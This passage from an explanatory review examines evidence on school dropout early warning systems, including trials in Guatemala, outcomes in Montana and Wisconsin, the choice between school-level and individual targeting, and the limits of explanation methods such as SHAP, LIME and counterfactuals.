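Chance could easily have produced the differences between the three overall effects. Haimovich and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from advice on how to prevent dropout.

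The trial does not rule out an effect from the list. The two groups with a list averaged a 1.2-point reduction in dropout, 0.3 points less than the group without one. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives an interval of about 0.9 points on either side of that difference, so the list could have reduced dropout by up to about half a point more, or made the program somewhat less effective. Only about 63% of the schools that should have received a list said they did. Allowing for that, the largest plausible benefit in schools that received one is a little under 1 point.

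The list may not have helped more because teachers probably already knew about many of the pupils at risk. When the ministry had earlier required schools to flag such pupils, they flagged fewer than 5% of those who later left after sixth grade, while the model could identify 82%. But each flag had created extra paperwork, so teachers probably knew about many more pupils than they reported. Teachers can also find someone who needs help fairly easily when a third of the class will leave.

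The results for boys and girls suggest that the list changed whom schools helped. Boys were 13% less likely than girls to drop out, yet before the program, school staff marked them as at risk 50% more often. All of the benefit went to boys in schools with only the training, while boys and girls benefited equally in schools with a list. The researchers think the lists corrected a mistaken belief about who was likely to drop out.

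The results suggest that the list made the program fairer without making it more effective overall. Girls did better with the list than without it, but boys did worse by a slightly larger amount. This would make sense if teachers had a fixed amount of time and the list led them to shift some of it from boys to girls. The estimates for each sex are uncertain, and the researchers call this evidence suggestive.

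The reminders did not seem to help either. Principals said in focus groups that the messages were too frequent and confusing. The messages also appeared next to links to the researchers' surveys, which gave these schools extra work.

Principals' survey answers fit the idea that the training mattered most. About two months after it, principals in program schools ranked dropout prevention higher among their tasks and reported giving at-risk pupils more support, by 0.61 standard deviations. By the next school year, the increase in support was only 0.12 standard deviations. The principals were reporting their own behavior, and only about one in four schools provided data for the early comparison. Some principals may also have reported what they thought the ministry wanted to hear, because they had just attended a session where it told them to support at-risk pupils.

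### Was it worth the money?

ENTRE cost $2.91 per pupil, including its design and the value of the time that principals and teachers spent on it. Given the 1.3-point effect, that is about $220 for each pupil kept in school, with a range of $140 to $580 based on the ends of the interval.

Haimovich and colleagues estimate that the program returned almost $19 in higher future earnings for every dollar spent. This implies a benefit of around $4,000 for each pupil who stayed, with future earnings discounted by 5% a year. If the true effect was at the low end of the interval, the return would still be about $7 per dollar. The larger uncertainty is how long the pupils stayed. The researchers checked enrollment only in April 2019, so a pupil who left seventh grade that June would count as a success, although a few extra months of school would probably raise their earnings very little.

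The researchers also compare ENTRE with scholarships and cash payments to families. They calculate that ENTRE produced 0.70 additional years of schooling per $100, compared with 0.01 to 0.17 for the other programs, according to a review by the research network J-PAL. Their comparison favors ENTRE because they leave out design costs and assume that each pupil who enrolled in seventh grade gained a full year. Cash payments also reduce families' poverty, which this measure doesn't include.

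The training and manual made up about 92% of the program's cost, so the list and reminders cost about 23 cents per pupil. At that price, the list would need to reduce dropout by only about 0.1 percentage points to be as cost-effective as the whole program. Even a trial with 4,000 schools was far too small to detect an effect that small. It is therefore reasonable for a ministry that already has the data to send out lists, but it should not expect them to replace the training.

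### Montana's graduation rates

Montana has the most direct evidence on high school graduation, but it did not randomly assign schools to use its system. Clausen and colleagues compared graduation in the same schools with and without the system, adjusting for statewide trends and differences in student characteristics. Their records covered students who started ninth grade between 2007–08 and 2017–18.

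They did this for individual students, by whether a school had uploaded their data and so received a risk score for them, and for whole schools:

| Comparison | Difference in chance of graduating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Student had a score, without school or student controls | +0.9 points | −0.5 to 2.3 |
| Student had a score, with controls | +3.0 points | 2.0 to 4.0 |
| School used the system at all that year | +0.4 points | −0.2 to 1.0 |
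| School uploaded data more than once that year | +0.8 points | 0.2 to 1.4 |

The 3-point difference is the most impressive figure but the hardest to trust, because schools chose which students' data to upload. They often chose students they were worried about, which would make the system look less effective than it was. But students had to stay in school long enough to get a score, so one who dropped out in October could not appear in a January upload. That would make the system look more effective. The researchers can't tell how far these biases cancel out.

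The comparisons between schools avoid most of this problem because they count every student, with or without a score. They show much smaller differences. Using the system at all was not clearly associated with graduation, but students in schools that uploaded data more than once a year were 0.8 percentage points more likely to graduate. For a school with 125 students in each grade, that is one more graduate a year.

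Even this difference may not be due to the system. A school might start uploading data regularly because it has a new principal determined to reduce dropout, and that principal would probably take other steps too. Comparing each school with itself over time removes the effect of anything that stays the same, such as the school's location, but not the effect of a new principal. Some schools that used the system also qualified for extra state support, including one-on-one coaching for their leaders.

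The schools that used the system most were in poorer neighborhoods than schools that never used it, and their students had lower average scores on the ACT, a college admissions test. But they also paid teachers more, about $49,000 a year on average compared with $40,000. Clausen and colleagues warn readers to treat the 0.8 points as the combined effect of everything that distinguished the heavy users. They suggest that future studies run experiments on matched pairs of schools.

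### Large improvements without a comparison group

The biggest reported gains come from the GRAD Partnership, which helps US schools set up teams that monitor attendance, behavior and grades and respond to problems. *Building and Sustaining Student Success* (Balfanz and Byrnes, 2026) reports that in schools' third year with a team, course failure was 17 percentage points lower and chronic absence 10 points lower than before the team started. If the teams caused these changes, they were several times as effective as EWIMS.

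But the report's overview compares schools only with their own past. Chronic absence in the United States rose sharply during the pandemic and has since fallen, so many schools would have improved without a team. Schools may also be more likely to seek help after an especially bad year, and the next year would usually be better anyway.

Balfanz and Byrnes also write that the gains accelerate the longer schools take part, but this may be partly because different schools were in each group. They describe the 10-point fall in chronic absence after three years as a 20% decline, so about 50% of students had been chronically absent at the start. The 6-point fall after two years was an 18% decline, so the starting rate was only about 33%. The schools in their third year therefore had more room to improve. To show that the gains accelerate, the researchers would need to follow the same schools through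 all three years and compare them with similar schools outside the program.

### Trials in colleges

It is easier for colleges than for schools to test whether predictions help students, because colleges can randomly choose which students' counselors receive them. Simone Plak and colleagues did this with first-year students at a Dutch university. Giving counselors each student's predicted risk did not reduce dropout or improve academic results, even though the predictions were fairly accurate.

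American trials have mostly tested predictions together with more advising. The largest involved roughly 10,000 students at 11 universities who had low incomes or were the first in their families to attend college. The universities offered about half of them extra advising, supported by data on their progress. Ithaka S+R, a research organization that evaluated the trial, found no clear improvement across the universities, but students at Georgia State University did benefit. Georgia State was already using predictive alerts for all its students, including those in the control group, so the improvement there probably came from the additional time with advisers.

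## Does help need to be targeted by individual prediction?

If extra help works equally well for every student with room to improve, Wisconsin could gain as many graduates by choosing students by school as by using individual risk scores, but nobody has shown that it does. In Honduras, individual predictions found many more future dropouts than a list of high-dropout schools did. In a New York experiment with reminders, starting with the students at greatest risk worked worse than choosing students at random.

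### The case for choosing schools

Perdomo and colleagues trained their new model on data about Wisconsin's eighth graders and their schools and districts. They trained a second model, with the same algorithm, on only the school and district data, such as average test scores, household incomes and spending per student. This second model therefore gave classmates identical scores.

Of the 11% of students the first model rated riskiest (the individual list), 61% graduated on time. On the second model's list of the same size (the school-based list), 68% did.

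Suppose a program raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, which is close to the estimated effect of the high-risk label, for any student whose chance is below 95%. The total gain then depends only on how many such students the program reaches. Both lists contain only such students, since even on the school-based list no student had more than an 85% chance of graduating according to the individual model. Wisconsin has about 65,000 public school students in each grade, so a list of 11% of them has about 7,150 students. Raising their chances by 5 points would produce about 360 extra graduates with either list.

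The argument also holds for larger effects. Perdomo and colleagues consider effects of up to 12 points plausible, and a student with an 85% chance could still gain all 12.

Choosing schools has other advantages. The state needs less data about each child and can easily explain the choice to parents. It can pay for things that help a whole school, such as smaller classes. It can also start when children first enroll, years before they have a record of absences or failed tests. The school-based list was also more balanced by sex, at 52.5% male compared with nearly 63% for the individual list.

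### What the argument assumes

The most important assumption is that help raises every student's chance of graduating by the same 5 points. If that were true, helping 7,150 students with a 90% chance of graduating would do as much good as helping 7,150 with a 60% chance. A model would only have to leave out students who were almost certain to graduate, so greater accuracy would add very little. The 5-point estimate comes only from students near the DEWS cut-off, so it may not apply to students at much higher risk.

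Suppose instead that the program works for one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate. The individual list contains about 2,790 of these students and the school-based list about 2,290, so the program would produce about 350 extra graduates with the individual list and 290 with the school-based one. That difference would be a good reason to use individual data.

The difference could also favor the school-based list. Students on that list attended 91% of the time, compared with 88% for the individual list, and their test scores were not as far below average. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that these students are closer to graduating and may respond better to help. Wisconsin's data can't settle this because they don't show who received help.

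The argument also depends on segregation. Wisconsin's districts differ so much by income and race that you can infer a lot about a student from their school. Even with individual data, the full model predicted similar chances of graduating for most students in the same school. Perdomo and colleagues think the result may hold in similar Midwestern states, such as Minnesota and Illinois, but caution against applying it to places like New York City.

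Even in Wisconsin, individual data improved the ranking more than a comparison of the two lists suggests. The reported gains imply that the AUC rose from about 0.80 to 0.89, which would cut the share of pairs of students with different outcomes ranked in the wrong order from 20% to 11%. Perdomo and colleagues call the improvement slight, which describes the change among the 11% of students at the top of the risk list better than the change in the ranking as a whole.

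Nongraduates are also less concentrated in a few schools than they may appear. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of nongraduates, and these five schools have graduation rates close to 70%. Raising those rates to 90% would add roughly 430 graduates a year, more than the 360 in the example. But that would require a 20-point improvement and would not reach the 90% of nongraduates who attend other schools.

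Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge that the school-based list misses struggling students in better schools. About 10% of all students were not on it even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. In a grade of 65,000, that is 6,500 students, almost as many as the list contains. They argue that these students attend schools with more resources and fewer students at risk, so staff are more likely to have time for them. They also report that the very best schools have almost no struggling students. Fewer than 1 in 2,000 of the state's students both attended a school in the safest 11% and had less than an 85% chance of graduating. But that means most of the missed students are in ordinary schools, where counselors may have little time to spare.

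School-level data can help a state decide where to send money, but a counselor can't use it to decide which of 430 students to call first. A state could fund schools this way and let staff choose the students, with or without individual scores. In the Guatemalan trial, schools that chose pupils without a list reduced dropout about as much as schools that had one.

### Why Honduras looks different

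Adelman and colleagues simulated a dropout prevention program for sixth graders that cost $200 per pupil and had 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 places. They compared three ways to fill the places: with pupils in the poorest municipalities, pupils in the schools with the highest dropout rates, or pupils with the highest individual risk scores. The table shows what share of the places went to pupils who did drop out.

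| Country | Places | Poorest municipalities | High-dropout schools | Individual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | 5,000 | 45% | 93% | 99% |
| Guatemala | 10,000 | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| Guatemala | 20,000 | 35% | 73% | 78% |
| Honduras | 5,000 | 58% | 87% | 99% |
| Honduras | 10,000 | 60% | 82% | 99% |
| Honduras | 20,000 | 56% | 74% | 95% |

The researchers count money spent on pupils who would have stayed in school as misallocated, and write that individual prediction could reduce this waste by 30 to 80%. But the reductions in their table range from 17%, compared with choosing schools in Guatemala for 20,000 places, to over 98%, compared with choosing poor municipalities.

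These figures probably overstate the accuracy of individual prediction, because the simulation seems to use the same pupils the researchers used to build the models. When they tested the models on other pupils, the share of dropouts identified fell from 81% to 69% in Guatemala and from 78% to 72% in Honduras. A ministry choosing next year's pupils should not expect 99% of its places to go to future dropouts.

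Much of the apparent conflict with Wisconsin comes from how the two studies measure success. Adelman and colleagues count how many future dropouts get a place, while Perdomo and colleagues count how many extra students graduate if help works equally well for everyone. The individual list also does better in Wisconsin by the first measure, since it lowers the share of places going to students who would graduate anyway from 68% to 61%. The choice of list would hardly matter in Honduras by the second measure. If the program cut each pupil's risk by 5 percentage points, 20,000 places would keep about 1,000 pupils in school with either list, because most pupils in schools where three quarters drop out have a risk high enough to fall by that much.

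Honduras still differs from Wisconsin when the measure is the same. With 20,000 places, individual prediction beat school-based targeting by 21 percentage points, compared with 7 in Wisconsin and 5 in Guatemala. One likely reason is that age strongly predicts dropout in Honduras, even within a school, and school-based targeting can't account for age differences between classmates. A pupil one year older than otherwise similar classmates was about 9 percentage points more likely to leave, twice the difference in Guatemala.

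Dropouts can also be spread across many schools. In Guatemala, more than half of the sixth graders who left attended schools where most pupils stayed. A small program can fill its places from the schools with the highest dropout rates, but a program that wants to reach most dropouts also has to find pupils in other schools. Adelman and colleagues conclude that school-level targeting "also performs well" and may be the best choice when it is much cheaper to help many pupils in one place.

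### The student at greatest risk may not gain the most

All of these lists rank students or schools by risk. To get the most graduates from a limited number of places, a school needs to know how much each student would benefit. The total gain from helping a group of students S is:

G(S) = Σ τᵢ, summed over every student i in S, where τᵢ = pᵢ(with help) − pᵢ(without help)

A student's treatment effect is how much the help changes their chance of graduating. A school with limited places gains the most by giving them to the students with the largest treatment effects. A risk score estimates only a student's chance of graduating without help, so ranking by risk gives the best list only if the students at greatest risk also benefit most.

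Suppose a school is choosing students for tutoring:

| Student | Chance of graduating without tutoring | Chance with tutoring | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| Ben | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Carla | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

Ana works nights to support her family, so tutoring does little for her. Ben is failing algebra and needs the credit. If the school has one tutoring place and helps the riskiest student first, it chooses Ana and gains 2 points instead of the 15 it would gain by choosing Ben. With two places, it chooses Ana and Ben and gains 17 points, but Ben and Carla would have gained it 20. Ana may well deserve help more than anyone, but she needs a different kind, such as money that would let her work less.

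Researchers can estimate these gains by offering tutoring at random and comparing similar students who did and did not receive it. A school's past records aren't enough, because they show how each student did either with tutoring or without it, not both.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) studied reminders for community college students in New York City to renew their applications for federal financial aid, which US students must do every year. The colleges texted and emailed randomly chosen students, reminding them to file by a priority deadline of June 30. In 2017, when about 25,000 students took part, the reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43%.

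The researchers then asked how much of this gain the colleges would have kept if they could remind only half of the students. Because reminders had gone to students at random, the researchers could take any list of students and compare those who got reminders with those who did not.

| Half of the students reminded | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Least likely to file | Less than a third |
| Chosen at random | 50% |
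| Largest effects, as estimated by a flexible model | About 68% |
| Largest effects, as estimated by a simpler model based on the chance of filing | About 75% |

Texting the students least likely to file worked less well than texting students at random. Many of the least likely filers had probably left college or faced problems that a text message could not fix. Targeting worked best when it prioritized students with a middling chance of filing, since they were close enough to filing for a reminder to matter.

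In the simpler model, a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same amount, so it has the largest effect on students whose chance of filing is near 50%. If it multiplies the odds by 1.35, for example, a student's chance rises from 50% to about 57%, but only from 10% to 13% or from 90% to 92%.

A reminder is a light form of help, and the pattern could be different for tutoring or mentoring. In the Guatemalan trial, the estimated reduction in dropout was largest for the pupils at highest risk, so helping them first may have been right there. Schools therefore need evidence about the particular help they offer. Their estimates of treatment effects may not have to be very precise, since *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) shows that even very coarse estimates can lead to nearly the best choice of whom to help.

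Some schools will also want to help the students in most trouble first, even when others would gain more. That is a reasonable choice about fairness, but the help should work for those students.

### Better predictions or more places?

A state can spend money on a better model or on more places in support programs. In the Wisconsin example of 1,000 eighth graders, the new model would have reached ten more future nongraduates with 110 places than the DEWS high-risk label did. By this count, the better model was equivalent to about 60 extra places, because the state could have reached as many future nongraduates by keeping DEWS and also helping the 60 moderate-risk students.

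If help means a ten-minute conversation, 60 extra places take ten hours of a counselor's time, which probably costs less than building a better model. If it means tutoring at $1,500 per student, those places cost $90,000 for every 1,000 students, and improving the model looks much more attractive. But the extra places also help students who would otherwise get nothing. If help adds the same 5 points for everyone, going from 110 places to 170 increases the total gain by 55%, while the better model doesn't increase it at all.

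Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two options with a "prediction-access ratio". This is the extra gain from a small increase in the number of people helped, divided by the extra gain from a small improvement in prediction. In the simplest version of the model, the ratio is:

γ / α

α is the share of people the program can help, and γ is the correlation between predicted and actual benefits. (γ² is the share of the variation in benefits that the model explains.) If a program can help 5% of students and its model explains 4% of the variation, γ is 0.2 and the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4. Adding places is then the better investment unless it costs more than four times as much as a comparable improvement in prediction. When the outcome is yes or no, as with graduation, the ratio is usually even higher.

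The formula applies to predictions of benefit, but early warning systems predict risk. If risk and benefit are unrelated, a more accurate risk score does not raise the gain. Perdomo also assumes that the help benefits most people who get it and that the planner knows what each option costs.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) studies programs that aim to find the people in most need, regardless of how much they would benefit from help. It finds that improving prediction helps most when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. In between, where most real systems are, expanding capacity usually helps more, at least while there are fewer places than people in need. Large differences in cost between the two options can change this.

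They tested the idea on the records of about 275,000 German jobseekers. Around 15% of the spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. An employment office that used the model to choose a quarter of jobseekers for a closer look would find 56% of the long-term cases. To find 75%, it would have to look at about 40% of jobseekers.

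Other theoretical work compares targeting help by individual predictions with targeting it by averages for schools, hospitals or neighborhoods. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) finds that individual prediction does better only when inequality between these groups is low and the budget is large. When inequality is high, knowing someone's school already reveals a lot about their needs. A small budget runs out before the program has helped everyone in the worst-off schools.

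This result is consistent with the Wisconsin study's argument but doesn't independently support it, because Abebe and Hardt also worked on that study and the model again assumes that help adds a fixed amount for everyone, up to a maximum. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) extend the model in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* and find that choosing whole units works better than choosing individuals when data are expensive and individual needs are hard to predict. If a planner knew everyone's needs at no cost, choosing individuals could never do worse. Wisconsin already collected its students' records, so the cost of data is a weaker reason to choose whole units there than in a country that would first have to build a database.

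Whether help needs to be targeted also depends on how common the problem is. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025), which applies these ideas to eviction prevention, warns that untargeted outreach can be wasteful when few people face the problem. Helping every student makes more sense in a school where a third do not graduate than in one where 3% do not.

Choosing individuals doesn't always require a complex model. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which sorts people using at most four yes-or-no questions. It found between 1% and 8% fewer of the people in need than the complex model did, a loss the office could make up by screening more people. The tree fits on a sheet of paper, so a caseworker can see exactly why it selected someone.

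## What can an explanation of a risk score tell a teacher?

An explanation can show a teacher which facts about a student raised or lowered a risk score, but not why the student is struggling or what help would work. Two methods can also explain the same score differently. A school might get an explanation as a published rule, a list of how much each factor contributed, a change that would have altered the student's risk label, or a written summary.

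### Rules that explain themselves

Indicator systems don't need a separate explanation, because the rule that flags a student is also the reason for the flag. The State of Michigan's *Michigan EWIMS Implementation Guide* lists its rules in a short table. High school students get a flag if they miss at least 10% of instructional time, receive any suspension, fail any course or have a cumulative grade point average below 2.0. Students who miss 5% to 9% of instructional time get a "caution" instead. A teacher can work out that a student with 17 absences in a 180-day year is one absence short of an attendance flag.

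AIR (2024) emphasizes that EWIMS flags students for behaviors and conditions that can change, not for race, disability, family income or other factors outside the control of students and schools. Each flag therefore identifies something a school could try to change.

### What the DEWS ratings left out

The closest thing to an explanation in DEWS was the set of four ratings beside the overall label, for areas that the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction called "malleable". Three of the ratings came from fixed cut-offs, applied to the previous school year:

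| Rating | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | 12 days absent or fewer | 12.5 to 20 days | More than 20 days |
| Behavior | Half a day of suspension or less | More than half a day but under 3 days | 3 days or more |
| Mobility | No change of school | One change | More than one change |

The fourth rating, for test results, depended partly on the model. Students were rated high-risk if their scores were within one standard deviation of the median for students with a high overall risk, and the other two levels were assigned the same way. The rating showed which group a student's test results resembled, but not how much those results had affected the student's own overall risk label.

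A student could have four low-risk ratings and still be labeled high risk. In the example below, each input raises or lowers the score. The contributions are invented because the dashboard did not show any.

| Input | DEWS rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: the average student | | 90 |
| 12 days absent | Low risk | −1 |
| No suspensions | Low risk | 0 |
| No change of school | Low risk | +1 |
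| Test results typical of low-risk students | Low risk | −1 |
| Repeated a grade | No rating | −6 |
| Low family income | No rating | −4 |
| Classmates' test scores and attendance | No rating | −5 |
| **Score** | **High risk** | **74** |

A counselor looking at this student's page would see no sign of a problem except the label, and could not tell whether the model had detected a real problem or made a mistake. The ratings also left out information within the areas they covered. The behavior rating counted only days of suspension or expulsion, but the model also used the number of disciplinary incidents and whether they involved assault, drugs or weapons. A student with six incidents and no suspensions would have been rated low-risk for behavior.

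In many cases, the missing part of the explanation was probably the school. Perdomo and colleagues found that individual characteristics were only weakly related to graduation among students in the same school environment. Even if the explanation included the school, a counselor there could do little with it.

The state disclosed some of this. Its *Early Warning Systems* web page lists "demographics" among the inputs, along with test scores and attendance. The dashboard guide says that DEWS used demographics and the school to compare each student with "the most similar group of students possible". As a result, two students with identical attendance, behavior and test results could get different labels because of their race, though the guide's wording makes the use of race sound like a technical adjustment. The Markup reported that the DEWS Action Guide, which the state wrote to help schools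 use the predictions, did not mention race, gender or lunch status.

The state reasonably showed schools the factors they might be able to change. But EWIMS uses only such factors to flag students, so showing only those leaves nothing out.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

A fuller explanation of a DEWS score would cover every input, as the invented table does. The best-known way to calculate the contributions is SHAP, which is based on a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The SHAP value of factor i is:

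φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

n is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of factors that does not include i. v(S) is the model's average prediction when the factors in S have the student's own values and the program fills in the others from other students' records. The second bracket is the change in that average when the program adds factor i to S. The first bracket weights these changes so that φᵢ is the average change over every order in which the program could add the factors.

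With two factors there are only two orders. Suppose a student has many absences and a low test score, and the model gives these average predictions:

| Student's own values used for | Predicted chance of graduating |
|---|---|
| Neither factor | 90% |
| Absences only | 80% |
| Test score only | 84% |
| Both factors | 66% |

- If the program adds absences first, they lower the prediction by 10 points (90 to 80), and the test score then lowers it by 14 (80 to 66).
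- If it adds the test score first, the score lowers the prediction by 6 points (90 to 84), and absences then lower it by 18 (84 to 66).

The SHAP value for absences is the average of −10 and −18, or −14. The value for the test score is the average of −14 and −6, or −10. Together they add up to −24, the full difference between this student's 66 and the average of 90. With 40 factors there are more than a trillion sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts that work for certain kinds of model.

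An explanation can account exactly for a prediction that is wrong. *Incremental Predictive Value of LLM Tutoring Interactions for Student Performance* (2026) predicts students' scores from their conversations with an AI tutor. Its SHAP values, which show how much each input contributed to a prediction, matched the predictions to within a trillionth of a point, but the predictions missed the students' actual scores by up to 41 points.

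SHAP values are also easy to misread. In this model, typical attendance would raise the student's score by 18 points on average, to 84, because absences matter more for students with low test scores. A teacher who sees −14 for absences might expect a rise of only 14 points, to 80. A second model could predict 76% from absences alone and 80% from the test score alone, and make the same other two predictions as the first. It would give the student the same score and SHAP values, but typical attendance would raise the score only to 80. With Wisconsin's cut-offs, that change in attendance would move the student from high to low risk in the first model and from high to moderate in the second, and the teacher couldn't tell from the explanation which model was in use.

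*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that this problem is general. Common explanations of single predictions give the user no useful information about a model beyond the prediction itself, unless the user can assume that the model is fairly simple. This is a bigger problem for a system like DEWS, which pooled many algorithms, than for Montana's logistic regression.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) point out in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that the contributions also depend on how developers set up the data. DEWS had five inputs about changes of school and seven for race. A chart with one bar per input would have split both into small pieces and could have made them look unimportant. Adding up the related bars would fix this, but the chart's designer would have to think of doing so.

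### What would have changed the label

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the student's data that would change the prediction, such as "with ten fewer absences, the student's risk label would be moderate". It gives the teacher a target instead of a list of numbers. *KTCF* (2026) notes that researchers have studied counterfactuals less in education than in medicine or finance, though some have used them to explain predictions of course failure and dropout.

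Many changes to a student's data would usually alter the same label. For a DEWS student, one might be ten fewer absences, another never having repeated fourth grade, and another being White. A program that looks only for the smallest change could return any of these. Even the absences would be from the previous school year, so nobody could change them. Better attendance this year would affect next year's score, which would come from a new model.

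Le, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *From Student Risk Prediction to SC2R*, tried to produce only plans that students could carry out. They used past records from the Open University to predict whether students would pass their next assessment. For each student, their program searched for the least demanding set of actions, such as reviewing quizzes, that would raise the predicted chance of passing above a target. It then checked that the actions fit the available time and budget and did not alter fixed traits. On average, the 127,972 plans contained about one action and raised the predicted chance of passing by 38 percentage points.

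One plan in eight was still impossible in a smaller test of 200 cases, where the researchers also checked whether the activities would be available in time. The plans also depended heavily on the particular model. Their stability score was 0.66 when the researchers slightly altered the students' data, but only 0.23 when they retrained the model. Wisconsin retrained DEWS every year, so a student could have met a target based on one year's model and then found that the target was different under the next year's model.

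The 38-point gain is also only a change in the prediction. The program counts reviewing a quiz as extra clicks on it, and students who click more may pass more often because they are more motivated. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation does not show that following a plan would improve students' results.

### Written summaries

Language models can turn a risk score into a paragraph that a counselor can read quickly. *Beyond classical and contemporary models* (2025) describes a dropout-prediction system for distance learning that does this for each flagged student. The system retrieves passages about the institution's policies and past interventions, and a language model uses them to write a rationale with citations. The researchers tested the system on data from 4,423 students.

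The citations let a reader check what a policy says, but not why the risk model flagged the student. A language model given a student's file and a high-risk label could write a convincing paragraph about absences even if the score depended mostly on which school the student attends. It is safer to give the language model each factor's calculated contribution to the score and ask it only to put those numbers into words. Staff can then check the text against the numbers, although the text will repeat any flaws in them.

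### When methods disagree about the same student

Explanations can also conflict with each other. Swamy, Radmehr and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, compared five methods on models that predicted who would pass five online courses. They chose 100 students from each course and applied every method to the same predictions. Two of the methods were versions of SHAP. The others were:

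- **LIME**, which makes many slightly altered copies of a student's data, records the model's predictions for them and fits a simple formula to the results
- **DiCE**, which looks for the smallest changes that would reverse the prediction
- **CEM**, which looks for features that must be absent for the prediction to stay the same

The two versions of SHAP gave mostly similar explanations, and DiCE's were fairly close to them. LIME and CEM gave quite different results. In a ten-week course on signal processing, LIME put all the importance on the second half of the course, while CEM also gave weight to whether students watched the videos in week 1. A teacher using LIME might conclude that the first weeks did not matter, while one using CEM might decide to step in early. Across the five courses, the explanations depended much more on the method than on the course, even though the subjects ranged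 from microcontrollers to African cities.

The methods can disagree without four of them being wrong, because they measure somewhat different things. The researchers also had to convert the results to a common scale of importance, which removed the difference between factors that helped a student and factors that hurt. There was some overlap, as the five most important features from each method made a combined list of 13, when complete disagreement would have produced 25. But a teacher normally sees only one explanation and would not know that another method might have highlighted something else.

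To decide which method to trust, researchers need to test whether explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model uses. Swamy and colleagues compared explanations with the curriculum. The skills in week 5 of the signal processing course built on week 4, and three methods gave weight to students' work in week 4 when explaining predictions for week 5. For week 9, LIME failed to pick out the earlier weeks that students needed. But this test can mislead, because if the model ignored those weeks, a faithful explanation should leave them out.

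A more direct test is to remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the predictions change. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) did this for models that track what students have learned, and found that the highly ranked inputs did influence the predictions. However, it tested rankings for the students as a whole, and it warns that a stable overall ranking does not make the explanation for any one student reliable. It says researchers should test individual explanations before showing them to instructors.

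Teachers can judge whether an explanation fits their experience of students, but an explanation can sound sensible and still misdescribe the model. Asking teachers which explanation they trust therefore can't replace checking the explanations against the model. *Trusting the Explainers* (2022) and *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describe studies that showed LIME and SHAP explanations to expert educators to find out which they trusted.

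### A factor in the score need not be a cause

Even a faithful explanation describes the model, not the student's life. If a clerk wrongly recorded a low-income student as ineligible for free or reduced-price lunch, the student's DEWS score might rise, but the student would be no more likely to graduate.

The same problem affects factors that schools can change. Two quantities are easy to confuse:

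- the change in the score = f(student's data with ten fewer absences) − f(student's data)
- the effect on the student = P(graduates if the school prevents ten absences) − P(graduates if it does not)

A counterfactual explanation shows how a model's risk score would change if a student's record listed fewer absences, but a teacher choosing help needs to know how the student's actual risk would change if the student missed less school. These can differ a lot, because students with fewer absences also tend to differ in health, family circumstances and interest in school. When a model is trained on past records, the change in score includes some of the effect of these other differences.

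The Kentucky Department of Education's early warning tool shows schools a "Category Impact" number, which is intended to forecast how much an intervention in one category, such as attendance or behavior, would change a student's score. A large number for attendance means that a better attendance record would raise the score. It does not show that an attendance program would improve the record, or that the student would then be more likely to graduate.

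Dividing such a score into categories is also difficult. Infinite Campus, whose software produces the scores, says its algorithm uses interactions between data fields and compares students with averages for their school, district or postal code. One input might be the number of times a parent logged in to the school's website minus the number of unexcused absences, so it would belong to two categories at once.

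The cause of a student's difficulties may not be in the data. If a girl misses school because of depression and the data show only her absences, any explanation of her risk score will point to attendance. Her school could respond with an attendance contract when she needs treatment. The explanation is still useful if it leads a counselor to ask why she has been absent.

### Matching the explanation to its purpose

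Knowing how much each entry contributed to a score can help a counselor decide which to check first, but checking for errors mainly requires the data itself, with dates. For example, eighth graders' DEWS scores for 2020–21 used their sixth-grade test results because the pandemic had prevented the seventh-grade exams. An explanation listing only "low test results" would not have shown that the results were two years old. Each fall, Wisconsin also released preliminary scores based partly on the previous year's DEWS score, so even a correct explanation of a preliminary score might have been that last year's score was low.

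A teacher deciding how to help a student can use a rule or a list of contributions to start a conversation with that student. A counterfactual seems more useful for this decision because it suggests a change, but for the same reason it is more likely to mislead. Schools should treat it as advice only if a trial has shown that the suggested help works for similar students.

A published rule best serves families who want to contest a label. If Michigan's rule flags a student for 18 absences in 180 days and a parent shows that two were school trips, the corrected figure is 16 days, or about 9%, and the flag becomes a caution. With a trained model, the state would have to rerun the model on the corrected record. A counterfactual could show the parent beforehand whether removing two absences would change the label. Whatever their legal rights, families can use either explanation only if they know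 the label exists.

An auditor, by contrast, should not rely on explanations of individual scores. SHAP and LIME produce these explanations by running the model on altered records, some of which describe implausible students, such as one with perfect attendance and 30 days of suspension. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research showing that a dishonest developer can exploit this to make a biased model's explanations look harmless. The model could use race for realistic records and ignore it for implausible ones.

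The counterfactual "if this student were White" is useless to a counselor but helpful in an audit. An auditor with access to the model could change only the race on every student's record and count how many labels changed. This would measure the direct effect of race but miss the effect of stand-ins such as the percentage of non-White classmates. The auditor therefore also needs a full list of inputs and the error rates for each group.

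## Have explanations changed what staff do or what happens to students?

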